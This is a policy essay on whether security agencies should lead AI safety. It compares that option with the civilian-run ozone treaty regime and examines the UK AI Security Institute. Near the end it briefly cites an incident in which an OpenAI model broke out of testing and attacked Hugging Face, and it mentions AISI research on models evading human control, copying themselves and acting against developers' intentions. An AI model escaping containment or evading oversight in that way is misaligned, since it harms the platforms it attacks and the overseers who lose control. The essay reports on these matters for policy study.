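# Does putting national-security agencies in charge of AI safety bring resources and authority that ozone policy did without?

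## The case for and against giving AI safety to security agencies

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from the misuse, malfunction or loss of control of artificial intelligence. Since 2023 several governments have set up public bodies to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and security and defence agencies have become increasingly involved in that work. Supporters of putting these agencies in charge expect national-security status to bring money, experts cleared to see secret information, access to companies' models and the power to compel those companies. Critics expect agencies whose job is to compete with rivals to put winning ahead of reducing risk. The international agreements that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals are a useful comparison because they dealt with a danger to everyone and drew their money and legal force from environmental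 policy, with no security agency in charge. If AI safety can get money and legal force without security agencies in charge, the main reason for accepting the dangers of security control weakens.

### Securitization and three degrees of involvement

In international relations, securitization is the process by which an issue comes to count as a matter of security. The standard account is by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde (1998), and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) apply it to AI in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*. Somebody with standing, such as a president or an intelligence chief, presents an issue as an existential threat to something people value, and uses that threat to justify exceptional measures that ordinary politics would not allow. The threatened thing, called the referent object, is usually the state, but it can be an ecosystem or humanity as a whole.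 Until an audience accepts the claim, there is only a "securitising move", as E-IR's textbook introduction, *Securitisation Theory*, explains. The theory applies whether or not the threat is real. Wæver preferred "desecuritisation", the return of an issue to normal politics, because he was concerned about the power that securitization gives the state.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish threat-based securitization, which names an adversary and justifies secrecy and emergency action, from risk-based securitization, which focuses on the conditions that could lead to harm and justifies precautions such as safety margins. They coded 25 texts on AI from US government bodies, technical organisations and the press. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body to the president and Congress, militarization made up 10.67% of the codings and regulation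 3.34%. The report referred to China 696 times. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, militarization made up 1.60% of the codings and regulation 20.32%. This contrast fits the idea that a body's mandate shapes how it describes a danger, but it could also reflect party politics, since the two documents come from different administrations and most of the threat-based texts in the sample date from President Trump's first term.

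A civilian body can adopt security framing, describing its work as a national-security matter, and still run everything itself. The UK's AI Safety Institute, for example, became the AI Security Institute in 2025 but stayed in its civilian department. Security experts can also be more involved, assisting a civilian body that still makes the decisions. In *After Mythos*, a 2026 policy memo, Rosen and Covino propose something close to this for the United States. They want the intelligence agencies' coordinating office to combine classified threat reports with what the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian testing body in the Commerce Department, learns from industry. They also propose a reserve corps of experts with security clearances who would be ready to help in emergencies.

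National-security ownership goes further than letting cleared experts help, because a security or defence body holds the mandate, the budget or the final decision. For example, Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, gives the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, the final say on which models meet a secret threshold of hacking ability. In public debate, people often blur this difference and use evidence for letting cleared experts help to support the claim that their agency should decide.

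### The argument for

One argument for giving AI safety to security agencies is that they would bring money that safety testing lacks. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) observed that almost none of the new safety institutes had much funding, and that a handful of companies held most of the money, staff and expertise for testing. They called for "a massive public effort" to evaluate the gravest threats and develop countermeasures. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that a national-security framing "may attract enough support from defense-minded lawmakers", and would present spending on security as "a strategic co-investment by the government" instead of a regulatory burden. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his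 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that Congress would "appropriate trillions for chips and power", but that money would go to building AI, not testing it. Rosen and Covino ask for at least $84 million a year for CAISI, which suggests that a serious civilian testing body costs very little by the standards of defence budgets.

The expertise of people cleared to see classified information is harder to find outside security agencies. Companies test the products they plan to sell, but a hostile state may train a different kind of model, using military or intelligence data, for a purpose no company would consider. Zelikow and colleagues argue that to find out what such a model could do, evaluators have to explore dangerous capabilities deliberately, much as vaccine researchers work with live pathogens. Companies have little commercial reason to do this, and they "lack the threat intelligence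 or other classified information" that the task requires.

Security agencies can also bargain for developer access, which is an evaluator's ability to test a model, its safeguards or a company's internal evidence, often before release. Rosen and Covino point out that existing agreements appear to cover only models that companies mean to release, while the strongest models may stay in internal use for months or permanently. Zelikow and colleagues cite researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, who judged that companies could not feasibly protect their models at the highest security level without substantial government help. A company that needs this help has a reason to give a security agency access to its internal models.

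When trade fails, the alternative is coercive authority, the legal power to make a company disclose, test, change, delay or withdraw a model. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how little of this power civilian agencies still had. The one binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier development, a duty in Biden's order to share safety-test results, had lapsed when the order was repealed. The Defense Production Act, by contrast, lets the president compel companies to accept contracts that national defence requires, and that power might extend to AI. Arnold's own proposal would scale obligations with risk. Low-risk models would stay unregulated, while developers of the riskiest would work in government-audited data centres, with security-cleared staff and with their models and methods protected as state secrets.

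The argument also assumes that agencies would use the resources and authority they gain to reduce risk, by finding hazards, improving safeguards or changing releases so that harm becomes less likely. Some supporters rely on this assumption more than others. Arnold takes misuse and loss of control seriously but is at least as concerned that China could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, before the United States does. Money raised to counter that danger could pay for securing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, which would also keep them from criminals, but it could equally pay for developing AI faster.

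Zelikow and colleagues note that officials in Washington and London preferred to keep civilian institutes in the lead, and say they are "reluctant to second-guess these choices". So the most detailed case for using secret knowledge and public money favours having security agencies assist rather than take charge. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wants the government itself in charge, arguing that start-ups cannot withstand all-out espionage and that only the state can supply "a sane chain of command". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, which treats government control as a serious prospect, warns that a project without enough caution could damage national security more than the status quo does.

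### The argument against

The opposing argument begins with the fact that a defence ministry or an intelligence service exists to protect one country against others, and its leaders answer for how well they do that. In its AI strategy of January 2026, discussed by the Washington defence think tank CNAS (2026), the Pentagon aims for an "AI-first" fighting force and treats moving too slowly as the greater risk.

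Safety work can conflict with a security agency's other aims. Testing delays a release, a safeguard may block a capability that soldiers or spies want, and an international agreement restricts the agency's own side as well as the rival. If a measure slows the agency's own side and nobody can be sure the rival will follow, the agency's mission gives it a reason to drop the measure. The result is subordination, in which risk reduction gives way to a conflicting military, competitive or political aim. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that politicians who equate AI leadership with national security also create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that military adoption of AI lowers the thresholds of acceptable risk. If *Mutually Assured Deregulation* is right about politicians, keeping the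 agencies out would not be enough, since security framing could weaken regulation even without them.

Secrecy then makes the loss hard to see. Mingyan Liu, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no qualified outsider placed to catch mistakes. The agency also has its own interests in the models. Defense One (2026) reported that it was discussing access to them with developers while it helped to prepare the classified tests. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary from a British defence think tank, accepts that governments may have good reason to demand access. It objects to criteria that no one outside can read, and contrasts them with the published legal powers of the European Union's AI Office.

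Critics also appeal to history. In *Against Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 reply to *Situational Awareness*, Gideon Futerman draws on Nathan Sears's study of ten dangers presented as threats to all humanity, from atomic weapons to the loss of biodiversity. Sears found that efforts to deal with these dangers failed when the great powers treated them as matters of national survival. Plans for international control of atomic energy, for instance, failed after 1945 because of the fear of losing an arms race. Futerman concludes that treating an issue as a matter of national security makes the priority "a quest for supremacy, rather than a quest for safety". Sears lists the ozone hole as at least a partial success, and it was treated as a threat to humanity rather than to a nation. An issue can therefore be treated as urgently as a security threat without being assigned to a security agency.

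The history is suggestive, but the argument cannot rest on it alone. Sears counts a case as a failure when states respond inadequately to the danger, and states in fierce competition will rarely respond adequately, so the finding is partly built into the definition. Ozone-depleting chemicals also gave no great power the kind of military advantage that nuclear weapons did or that AI may. This difference weakens both the historical evidence and the comparison between ozone and AI.

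Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that national measures sometimes protect everyone. A state that fears AI-designed pathogens may require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, which also makes people in other countries safer. Rivalry can help too, since stronger security meant to stop China from copying an American model also keeps the model from terrorists. But the same rivalry can lead states to militarise the technology, race with less care and, in an extreme case, attack each other's data centres. In their view, the most important factor is whether officials see the AI system or the foreign competitor as the main threat. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, distinguishes a race to dominate from a race to avoid disaster, and warns in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that "Conflating these races invites catastrophe."

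Others doubt there is much conflict. When the UK institute changed its name, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that "security and safety are issues that go hand in hand", as Chris MacKenzie reported in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*. This is most persuasive where a failure would hurt the agency itself, as when a military planning system ignores orders. It is less so for harms that fall on civilians or that only a slower schedule would prevent. Safety also includes accidents and faults, whereas security usually implies an attacker. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) compares looking only at misuse to checking the pilot and ignoring the aeroplane. An agency could thus do excellent work against attackers while nobody takes responsibility for malfunctions.

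### Securitization as a self-fulfilling prophecy

Many people on both sides assume that security agencies will inevitably take over. The policy writer Anton Leicht disputed this in March 2025 in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*. Defence contracts for AI were then a tiny part of the US defence budget. When President Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, he spoke almost entirely of civilian benefits and risks.

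Leicht argued that the people predicting a takeover often stood to gain from one. Leading developers could use close ties with government to shut out newcomers, defence-technology firms could expect contracts, and safety advocates had found a message that Republicans might accept. Researchers then rewrite their proposals in security terms to fit the forecast, funders and officials follow, and the forecast comes true before anybody has decided whether it should. He thought the result would be hard to undo, because people come to defend secrets, contracts and budget lines. He also expected secrecy to weaken outside experts and democratic oversight, and a military race to encourage the corner-cutting that safety advocates had hoped to prevent.

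By the summer of 2026, Leicht had stopped treating a takeover by security agencies as avoidable. In *Locked Down*, he calls his new position "optimistic fatalism," meaning that the risks are real, states will act on them, and the remaining task is to spread the power around. He mostly cites events as evidence, including one in which an OpenAI model broke out of testing and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This fits poorly with his earlier account, since dangerous incidents would have drawn in the agencies whatever anyone had predicted. He still worries about secrecy, because once the key information is classified, intelligence agencies can always say that only they understand the problem, and people without a clearance cannot check. He wants civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators to hold part of the authority. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National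 Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* would put more of it in a single civilian body, an enlarged CAISI with a clear mandate for large-scale AI risks.

### How to judge a case

More money is the easiest benefit to measure, but it may not make AI safer. A civilian institute with $10 million a year might find ten dangerous flaws in a model and persuade the developer to repair eight before release. If the government moved the work to a defence agency and raised the budget to $100 million, the agency might find forty flaws but report only five, keeping the rest secret because they could be useful against an enemy running similar software. Testing would have improved, but the developer would repair at most five flaws instead of eight. The larger budget also wouldn't prove that the work had to move to a defence agency, since the legislature might have given the institute the same money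 after a bad accident.

Four questions get closer to the point in any real case:

1. **What did security involvement supply?** It may have supplied money, cleared expertise, developer access or coercive authority. Proposals and announcements do not count until something arrives.
2. **Was security status necessary to get it?** The best evidence is a civilian body that obtained the same thing, or tried and failed.
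3. **Did risk fall?** Somebody must have found a hazard, improved a safeguard or changed a release. A test that nobody acts on shows only that the agency can test.
4. **Did another aim prevail?** This requires an actual conflict, in which officials gave up some risk reduction for a military, competitive or political purpose.

An agency can do well on the third question and badly on the fourth if it fixes many flaws but backs down when a fix threatens something its superiors want more. Secrecy hides successes as well as failures, so a missing public record is weak evidence in either direction. The ozone agreements are mainly relevant to the second question, because governments had to find money and legal force for them without their security agencies.

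## The money and legal power behind the ozone agreements

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic chemicals that companies once sold in huge quantities as refrigerants, aerosol propellants, solvents and foam-blowing agents. Some last more than a century, long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, forming chlorine monoxide, then loses the oxygen and reacts with another ozone molecule. The ozone layer blocks most of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and damages crops, so its loss would harm people everywhere, whichever country had released the CFCs. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) projected in the Federal Register (1987), the US government's official journal, that about 40% of the ozone would be gone by 2075 if CFC use grew moderately.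 It expected about 3 million extra deaths from the more common skin cancers among Americans then alive or born by 2075.

Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. They agreed to freeze their production and consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut them to 80% of those levels from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998. They agreed only to a freeze, from about 1992, for three halons, which are firefighting chemicals whose bromine destroys ozone more efficiently than the chlorine in CFCs. Later amendments turned the cuts into phase-outs. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that don't harm the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases.

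### Money

Governments paid for research first. In *Public Law 95-95* (1977), which amended the Clean Air Act, the US Congress told the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the civilian weather and oceans agency, to monitor the stratosphere continuously so it could detect changes early. Congress told NASA, the civilian space agency, to continue its research on the physics and chemistry of the ozone layer, and told other civilian bodies to support research on crops, ecosystems and human health.

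Money for complying with the treaty came later. CFCs were cheap, and China and India refused to join unless richer countries helped pay for substitutes. In 1990 the parties agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which uses contributions from developed countries to cover the extra costs developing countries face in giving up the chemicals, such as converting a refrigerator factory. The US share has come through the budgets of the State Department and EPA.

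The Multilateral Fund's budget grew from an initial $160 million for 1991–1993 to $965 million for 2024–2026. According to the Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, countries pledged $5.14 billion from 1991 to 2025, and the Fund approved $4.49 billion in spending and paid out $3.90 billion. The pledges average about $147 million a year.

The latest funding round was less generous. The treaty's expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, allAfrica reported in *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. Only $360 million of that was new money, and the other $335 million was unspent funds from earlier years. The total is 41% to 57% of the estimated need. Reluctance to pay may not be the only reason for the shortfall, since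 the fund has also had trouble spending the money it had.

The new contributions alone come to $120 million a year, more than the $84 million minimum that Rosen and Covino propose for CAISI. Environmental politics has therefore sustained for 35 years the level of funding that a serious AI testing body would need. The comparison is imperfect because most of the Fund's money pays for projects in developing countries, where governments and manufacturers have an obvious interest in keeping it going, while a testing institute has fewer groups with a reason to defend it.

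### Expertise

In May 1985 a team from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since the late 1970s. No atmospheric model had predicted this. Some scientists suspected chlorine from CFCs, while others suspected solar activity or winds lifting ozone-poor air from below. Measurements could distinguish between these explanations, because chlorine destroying ozone should leave a lot of chlorine monoxide in the air inside the ozone hole. In 1986 a ground expedition measured 20 to 50 times as much chlorine monoxide as scientists had observed elsewhere in the atmosphere.

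In August and September 1987, NASA, NOAA and other institutions flew two research aircraft over Antarctica from Punta Arenas in southern Chile. One of them, the ER-2, could fly about 18 kilometres up, in the layer where ozone was vanishing, and carried instruments that measured ozone and chlorine monoxide. In late August, chlorine monoxide rose steeply as the plane crossed into the polar air, but ozone had hardly changed. By 16 September, which happened to be the day of the signing in Montreal, more than half of the ozone there was gone, and ozone dropped wherever chlorine monoxide jumped. Winds might have made the two gases vary together, but they would not easily explain why the chlorine monoxide appeared first and the ozone disappeared over the following weeks.

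The scientists came mostly from universities and civilian agencies, and they published their results. None of the argument depended on classified information, so sceptics could check it.

The flights came too late to shape the 1987 treaty. That December the EPA still described their data as preliminary and assumed, in its own rule, that CFCs had nothing to do with the Antarctic hole. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, stresses in his book *Ozone Diplomacy* that governments acted before the science was settled. The research had more influence on what followed. In March 1988 a large scientific panel led by NASA reported that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere, and within two weeks DuPont, the largest CFC producer, said it would stop making them.

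Companies had a different sort of expertise. Engineers who cleaned circuit boards or designed refrigerators knew far better than any official which uses of CFCs they could give up, and how soon. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, the policy scholar Edward Parson gives the treaty's technology panels, where such engineers worked alongside government experts, much of the credit for its later, deeper cuts. Governments got this knowledge by inviting people from industry to take part, which required no security clearances.

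### Access to company data

The Montreal limits were percentages of 1986 output, so EPA could not enforce them until it knew what each company had made that year. The industry's trade association and a federal trade commission had only totals, which left out most of the chemicals. In December 1987 EPA ordered every firm that had produced, imported or exported the chemicals in bulk to report its 1986 quantities within 30 days. It used a general power in the Clean Air Act to demand information, and it skipped the usual public consultation because the request was simple and urgent.

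EPA believed the order affected only seven firms that produced the chemicals in the United States and fewer than 20 importers or exporters. A similar number of companies now develop frontier AI models. A firm that failed to report faced fines of up to $25,000 a day and could lose its claim to a share of future production. But a company might have gained from exaggerating its 1986 output, since a higher baseline would bring a larger share, so EPA asked for supporting documents such as production logs and customs papers. Companies could ask EPA to keep commercially sensitive figures confidential.

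Governments accepted a similar duty towards each other under Article 7 of the Protocol, which requires each party to report its annual production, imports and exports of the controlled chemicals to the Secretariat within nine months of the end of the year. These reports depend on governments' honesty and knowledge of their own industries, but the data are simple. A regulator needs to know how many kilograms of each chemical a factory made and where they went, but does not need to understand the company's manufacturing secrets.

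### Coercive authority

Congress gave EPA power over ozone-depleting chemicals ten years before the Montreal Protocol. Under the 1977 amendments, the head of EPA could regulate any substance or activity that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and thereby endanger public health or welfare. Congress knew that scientists were unsure and let EPA act without proof that ozone loss was happening, as long as it considered feasibility and cost. This precautionary standard mattered because the best review of the evidence when EPA proposed its 1987 rule had found no significant change in total ozone.

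Broad powers did not guarantee action. In 1978 EPA and the Food and Drug Administration banned CFCs from nearly all aerosol cans, which had accounted for over half of American consumption. The ban cut that use by about 95%, but other uses kept growing until total production passed its old peak. EPA suggested a general freeze in 1980, then dropped the idea as the problem came to seem less urgent. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued to force the agency to regulate, and the settlement set deadlines of December 1987 for a proposal and August 1988 for a final decision. This history weakens any claim that putting a civilian agency in charge is enough to reduce risks. But the lawsuit also depended on a public law that an outside group could read and ask a court to enforce, which would have been much harder with a secret standard.

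EPA's 1988 rule divided the permitted total among existing companies as allowances, in proportion to what each had produced or imported in 1986. A company that made 50 million kilograms of CFC-12, a common refrigerant, that year would have had an allowance of 50 million kilograms under the freeze, 40 million from 1993 and 25 million from 1998. It could sell part of its allowance to a competitor or switch to a less harmful chemical. CFC-113, a solvent, does about 80% as much damage per kilogram, so a company that gave up 10 million kilograms of CFC-12 could make 12.5 million kilograms of CFC-113.

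Allowances limited how much of the chemicals companies could sell but did not raise the cost of making them. As the chemicals became scarce, their price would rise, and the producers would keep the increase. EPA saw this problem and sought comments on charging a fee or auctioning the allowances, but the GAO, Congress's audit office, asked whether existing law allowed either.

In 1989 Congress passed an excise tax on ozone-depleting chemicals. It started in 1990 at $1.37 a pound for CFC-12, which itself sold for less than a dollar. A producer that had charged 80 cents a pound would have had to charge $2.17 to keep the same margin, so a substitute costing $2 would have become cheaper. By 1995 the tax had reached $5.35 a pound, which would have raised that producer's price to $6.15. Congress set the rate for each chemical according to the damage it did to ozone, but largely spared halons until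 1994 because users had few alternatives.

Congress then moved to end production altogether. Title VI of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 set a schedule for phasing out the worst chemicals and kept the precautionary standard, which was still in the U.S. Code's *Authority of Administrator* (2013). EPA's *The Accelerated Phaseout of Class I Ozone-Depleting Substances* describes the agency's July 1992 rule, which reduced the tradable allowances each year so that production of CFCs and halons would end by 2000. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993) moved the end of CFC production up to the start of 1996. Smugglers then began to bring in cheap CFCs from abroad, and customs officers, tax investigators and EPA pursued them.

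The treaty put pressure on countries that stayed out. It could not take effect until at least 11 governments representing two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, which reassured early joiners that their competitors would face the same limits. Parties also had to restrict trade in the chemicals with non-parties, as EPA noted in its regulations, so a country that refused to join would lose its main suppliers and customers. Developing countries that joined gained access to the Fund and had ten extra years to comply. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the treaty.

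Security agencies neither wrote nor enforced these measures. The closest equivalent in AI is the European Union's AI Act, which a civilian office enforces against the largest developers.

### What the armed forces contributed

Ozone policy did, however, draw on national-security work. NASA needed an aircraft that could carry instruments to high altitudes, and intelligence budgets had already paid to develop one. Its ER-2 is a civilian version of the U-2, the spy plane that Lockheed built in the 1950s to photograph the Soviet Union from heights its fighters couldn't reach. EPA's projections of future ozone loss came from a simplified version of a model built at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. Researchers at RAND, which began as an Air Force project, helped forecast how much CFC the world would use.

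The armed forces were also major users of the chemicals. They relied on halons to put out fires in tanks, ships and aircraft without harming the crew or ruining the equipment. They used CFC-113 to clean electronics and precision parts, and CFC-114 to cool warships. Their influence went well beyond their own purchases, because contractors had to follow military specifications for cleaning circuit boards, and companies often used the same methods for civilian products. A manufacturer that found a better solvent could not use it on military work until the Pentagon changed the specification.

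Military needs thus conflicted with reducing risk, and the armed forces won some concessions. Title VI allows the president to exempt halons and CFC-114 from the limits at particular sites or on particular ships if national security requires it and no adequate substitute exists. But each exemption lasts at most a year unless the president renews it, and it must be consistent with the Montreal Protocol. The security exception therefore operates within environmental law. EPA's allowance rule likewise covered any "individual, corporate, or governmental entity" that produced or traded the chemicals.

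The armed forces also helped to replace the chemicals. From 1988 defence officials worked with EPA and the electronics industry on a standard test that compared new cleaning methods with CFC-113, so that contractors could switch once an alternative performed as well. In 1992 Congress barred new defence contracts from requiring the worst ozone-depleting chemicals unless a senior official approved. For halons the military relied more on recycling, collecting the gas from retired equipment and storing it for uses with no good replacement. Some of those uses remain, including outside the military. Aircraft still carry halon 1301 to suppress fires because it has no effective alternatives, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

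Civilian agencies, not national-security agencies, ran ozone policy. EPA had the mandate and made the final decisions within the United States, the State Department handled negotiations, and research money went through civilian agencies. When Congress set up a committee in 1977 to coordinate ozone research, it made EPA the chair and named seven agencies as members, including NASA, NOAA and the National Cancer Institute, along with a State Department representative. Congress named no defence body, though EPA could invite one.

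The record weakens the claim that environmental policy managed entirely on its own. NASA might have found another way to sample the Antarctic stratosphere, but probably not as quickly or cheaply, and only the Pentagon could rewrite its own specifications. Ozone policy shows that a civilian agency can use national-security equipment and knowledge without giving up control of decisions. That is a better argument for the kind of assistance Zelikow and colleagues favour than for keeping security agencies away.

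### Measuring from outside

Scientists could measure the threat to the ozone layer without help from the companies that caused it, an advantage that AI safety often lacks. The British team found the Antarctic hole with a ground instrument, and NASA could look for the same losses by satellite. By the mid-1980s, air samples showed that the two most widely used CFCs were increasing in the atmosphere by about 5% a year. CFC-12 is also the same molecule whoever makes it, so any chemist could buy some and study how it behaved.

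Outside measurement can even expose cheating without anyone having to enter a factory. In 2018 NOAA scientists reported that CFC-11 levels in the air were falling more slowly than they should have been, although governments were reporting almost no production. Scientists later used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the extra CFC-11 to eastern China, and emissions fell soon afterwards.

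An air sample shows that somebody is releasing a gas, but finding the source takes a dense enough network of stations or an inspection on the ground. Measurements of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, still show a gap between what governments report and what is in the air. At their November 2026 meeting, the parties encouraged countries to share their observations voluntarily and asked for more analysis, but they could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions. Four months earlier, the Multilateral Fund's executive committee had decided to pilot projects that improve monitoring, according to *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026).

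Outsiders can study AI models that companies have released, and can sometimes observe the harm those models do. But they can't detect a model that a company uses only internally the way they can detect ozone-depleting chemicals in the air. The model's dangerous abilities may not show until somebody tests for them, which requires access to the model. Outsiders would learn little from sales figures or the amount of computing used in training about whether the model can break into a power company's network, or whether its safeguards can withstand a determined attacker. A company can also change the model or its safeguards after a test, so evaluators may need to test it repeatedly.

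An outside expert can check whether a piece of malicious software works, but even with access to a model, may lack the classified knowledge needed to judge whether its advice on building a nuclear weapon is correct. Ozone research never posed this problem, because scientists could explain the chemistry of ozone loss to the public without helping anyone cause more of it.

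## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before companies release them, with access that most outside researchers never get. It works closely with intelligence and defence bodies, but it is a research organisation inside a civilian department, and no security agency controls its mandate or budget. Ozone researchers had a similar arrangement when they flew a civilian version of a spy plane over Antarctica.

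### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable AI models, soon known as the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired it. His advisers included the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, the director of GCHQ (Britain's signals-intelligence agency), and a deputy national security adviser. That November, around its AI summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The government promised to continue the taskforce's annual funding for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money.

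The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that the institute was founded to study what the most advanced systems can do, give ministers independent evidence, and help developers improve security and alignment before release. Alignment means getting a system to behave as its developers intend. Ten other countries have since set up similar bodies, often with British help, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

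### The dispute over the name

In February 2025 the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle (2025), the technology secretary, argued in a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, that the name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyber-attacks. He added a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on threats such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He also announced that the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence.

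Kyle said the institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". Other parts of his department would deal with bias, through a programme to reduce it and work on checking that AI systems are fit for use.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group that wants AI to benefit society, objected to the omissions. Its associate director, Michael Birtwhistle, was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope, Mark Say reported in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. Birtwhistle accepted that governments must deal with security threats. But Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris, and he feared that the country's main AI body would now ignore a range of harms to people and society.

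Kyle and Birtwhistle could both be right about the past. Bias may never have been central to the institute's work, but Birtwhistle pointed out that the government had earlier promised to tackle such harms through the institute. Kyle named other programmes on bias but did not say who would now test frontier models for it.

Heidy Khlaaf (2025) is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry. She saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning towards military uses of frontier models. This worried her because hackers can attack these models and extract sensitive training data from them. She welcomed the possibility that AISI would investigate such risks, but warned against superficial testing in the name of security that would give the systems "a clean chit before they are ready". She also wanted evaluators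 to work independently of industry partnerships.

Khlaaf was describing a danger, not something AISI had done. Her point about independence applies whatever the institute is called, because a tester that needs companies' goodwill has a reason not to offend them.

### Work on loss of control

AISI has continued to study loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, although the Center for AI Policy feared that a focus on security would mean studying only misuse. Kyle himself warned in his statement that risks might come "from the models themselves". In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer to Parliament in March, Narayan said that AISI was researching both the abilities that could help a model evade human control and the tendency of models to act against their developers' intentions. AISI also supports the Alignment Project, a group of funders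 that is distributing up to £27 million for alignment research.

The AI Security Institute's website lists alignment and control among its research areas, along with tests of whether models can copy themselves or do their own AI research. The institute also studies how AI could influence people's views and how society can become more resilient as AI spreads. Its remit is therefore wider than weapons, hacking and crime, but does not include bias.

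AISI has also told the government unwelcome things about alignment. At the end of November 2026, its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. According to Hamza Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026), they told him that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that existing techniques could keep more capable systems safe. An institute that had narrowed its focus to foreign hackers and terrorists would have had little reason to write this letter.

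### Money, staff and computing

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) planned to give AISI £66 million in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, a drop of about 9%. Inflation will further reduce the value of the flat budget. The department described the later sums as enough to maintain current operations. They are about 0.4% of its planned research spending over those four years, and less than half of what it intends to spend on the National Measurement System, which maintains the country's measurement standards.

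AISI is nevertheless well funded for a body of its kind. Its budget is close to the $84 million a year that Rosen and Covino want for its American counterpart, CAISI, which has much less.

Most of AISI's more than 100 technical staff came from companies, universities and non-profit laboratories. Its chief technology officer and chief scientist both used to work at OpenAI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with drawing such people into government even though it pays less than private companies. AISI also has priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion, through national programmes for AI research and for very large supercomputers.

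Security framing is unlikely to explain much of this. The government found the £100 million and promised funding for the rest of the decade before it renamed the institute, and the budget fell slightly afterwards. The new name may have protected AISI from a larger cut, but there is no direct evidence of that.

The institute's name does not fully show how its work was framed, however. Hogarth said in 2025 that its focus had been on security "from the start", and the taskforce's advisers support him. Fear of AI-assisted weapons and cyber-attacks may well have helped persuade ministers to fund it in 2023. Even so, they funded a civilian body from a civilian research budget, so AISI did not need a security agency in charge to get the money.

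Supporters of security involvement have a better example from September 2026, when Narayan told Parliament that the government had committed £115 million to two AI programmes as part of its Defence Investment Plan. One is on biosecurity, and the other will build a team to respond when AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves with software tools) cause serious incidents. Both programmes are meant to reduce risk, and the sum equals almost two years of AISI's budget. Defence status did bring money here, although the government might have paid for the same work from another budget.

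### Help from the security agencies

The security agencies supply AISI with some of its staff. Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, was AISI's interim director before de Zoete, and some other staff have national-security backgrounds. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, gives AISI technical advice and has written joint guidance with it on preparing cyber defences for frontier AI. The defence laboratory's role is less clear, because Kyle announced a partnership without saying what the laboratory would do.

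The NCSC also helps organisations act on AISI's test results. AISI can find that a new model makes it easier to break into company networks, but it has no routine authority over those companies' defences. The NCSC already advises businesses and public services on security, so it can tell them what to fix before attackers get similar models.

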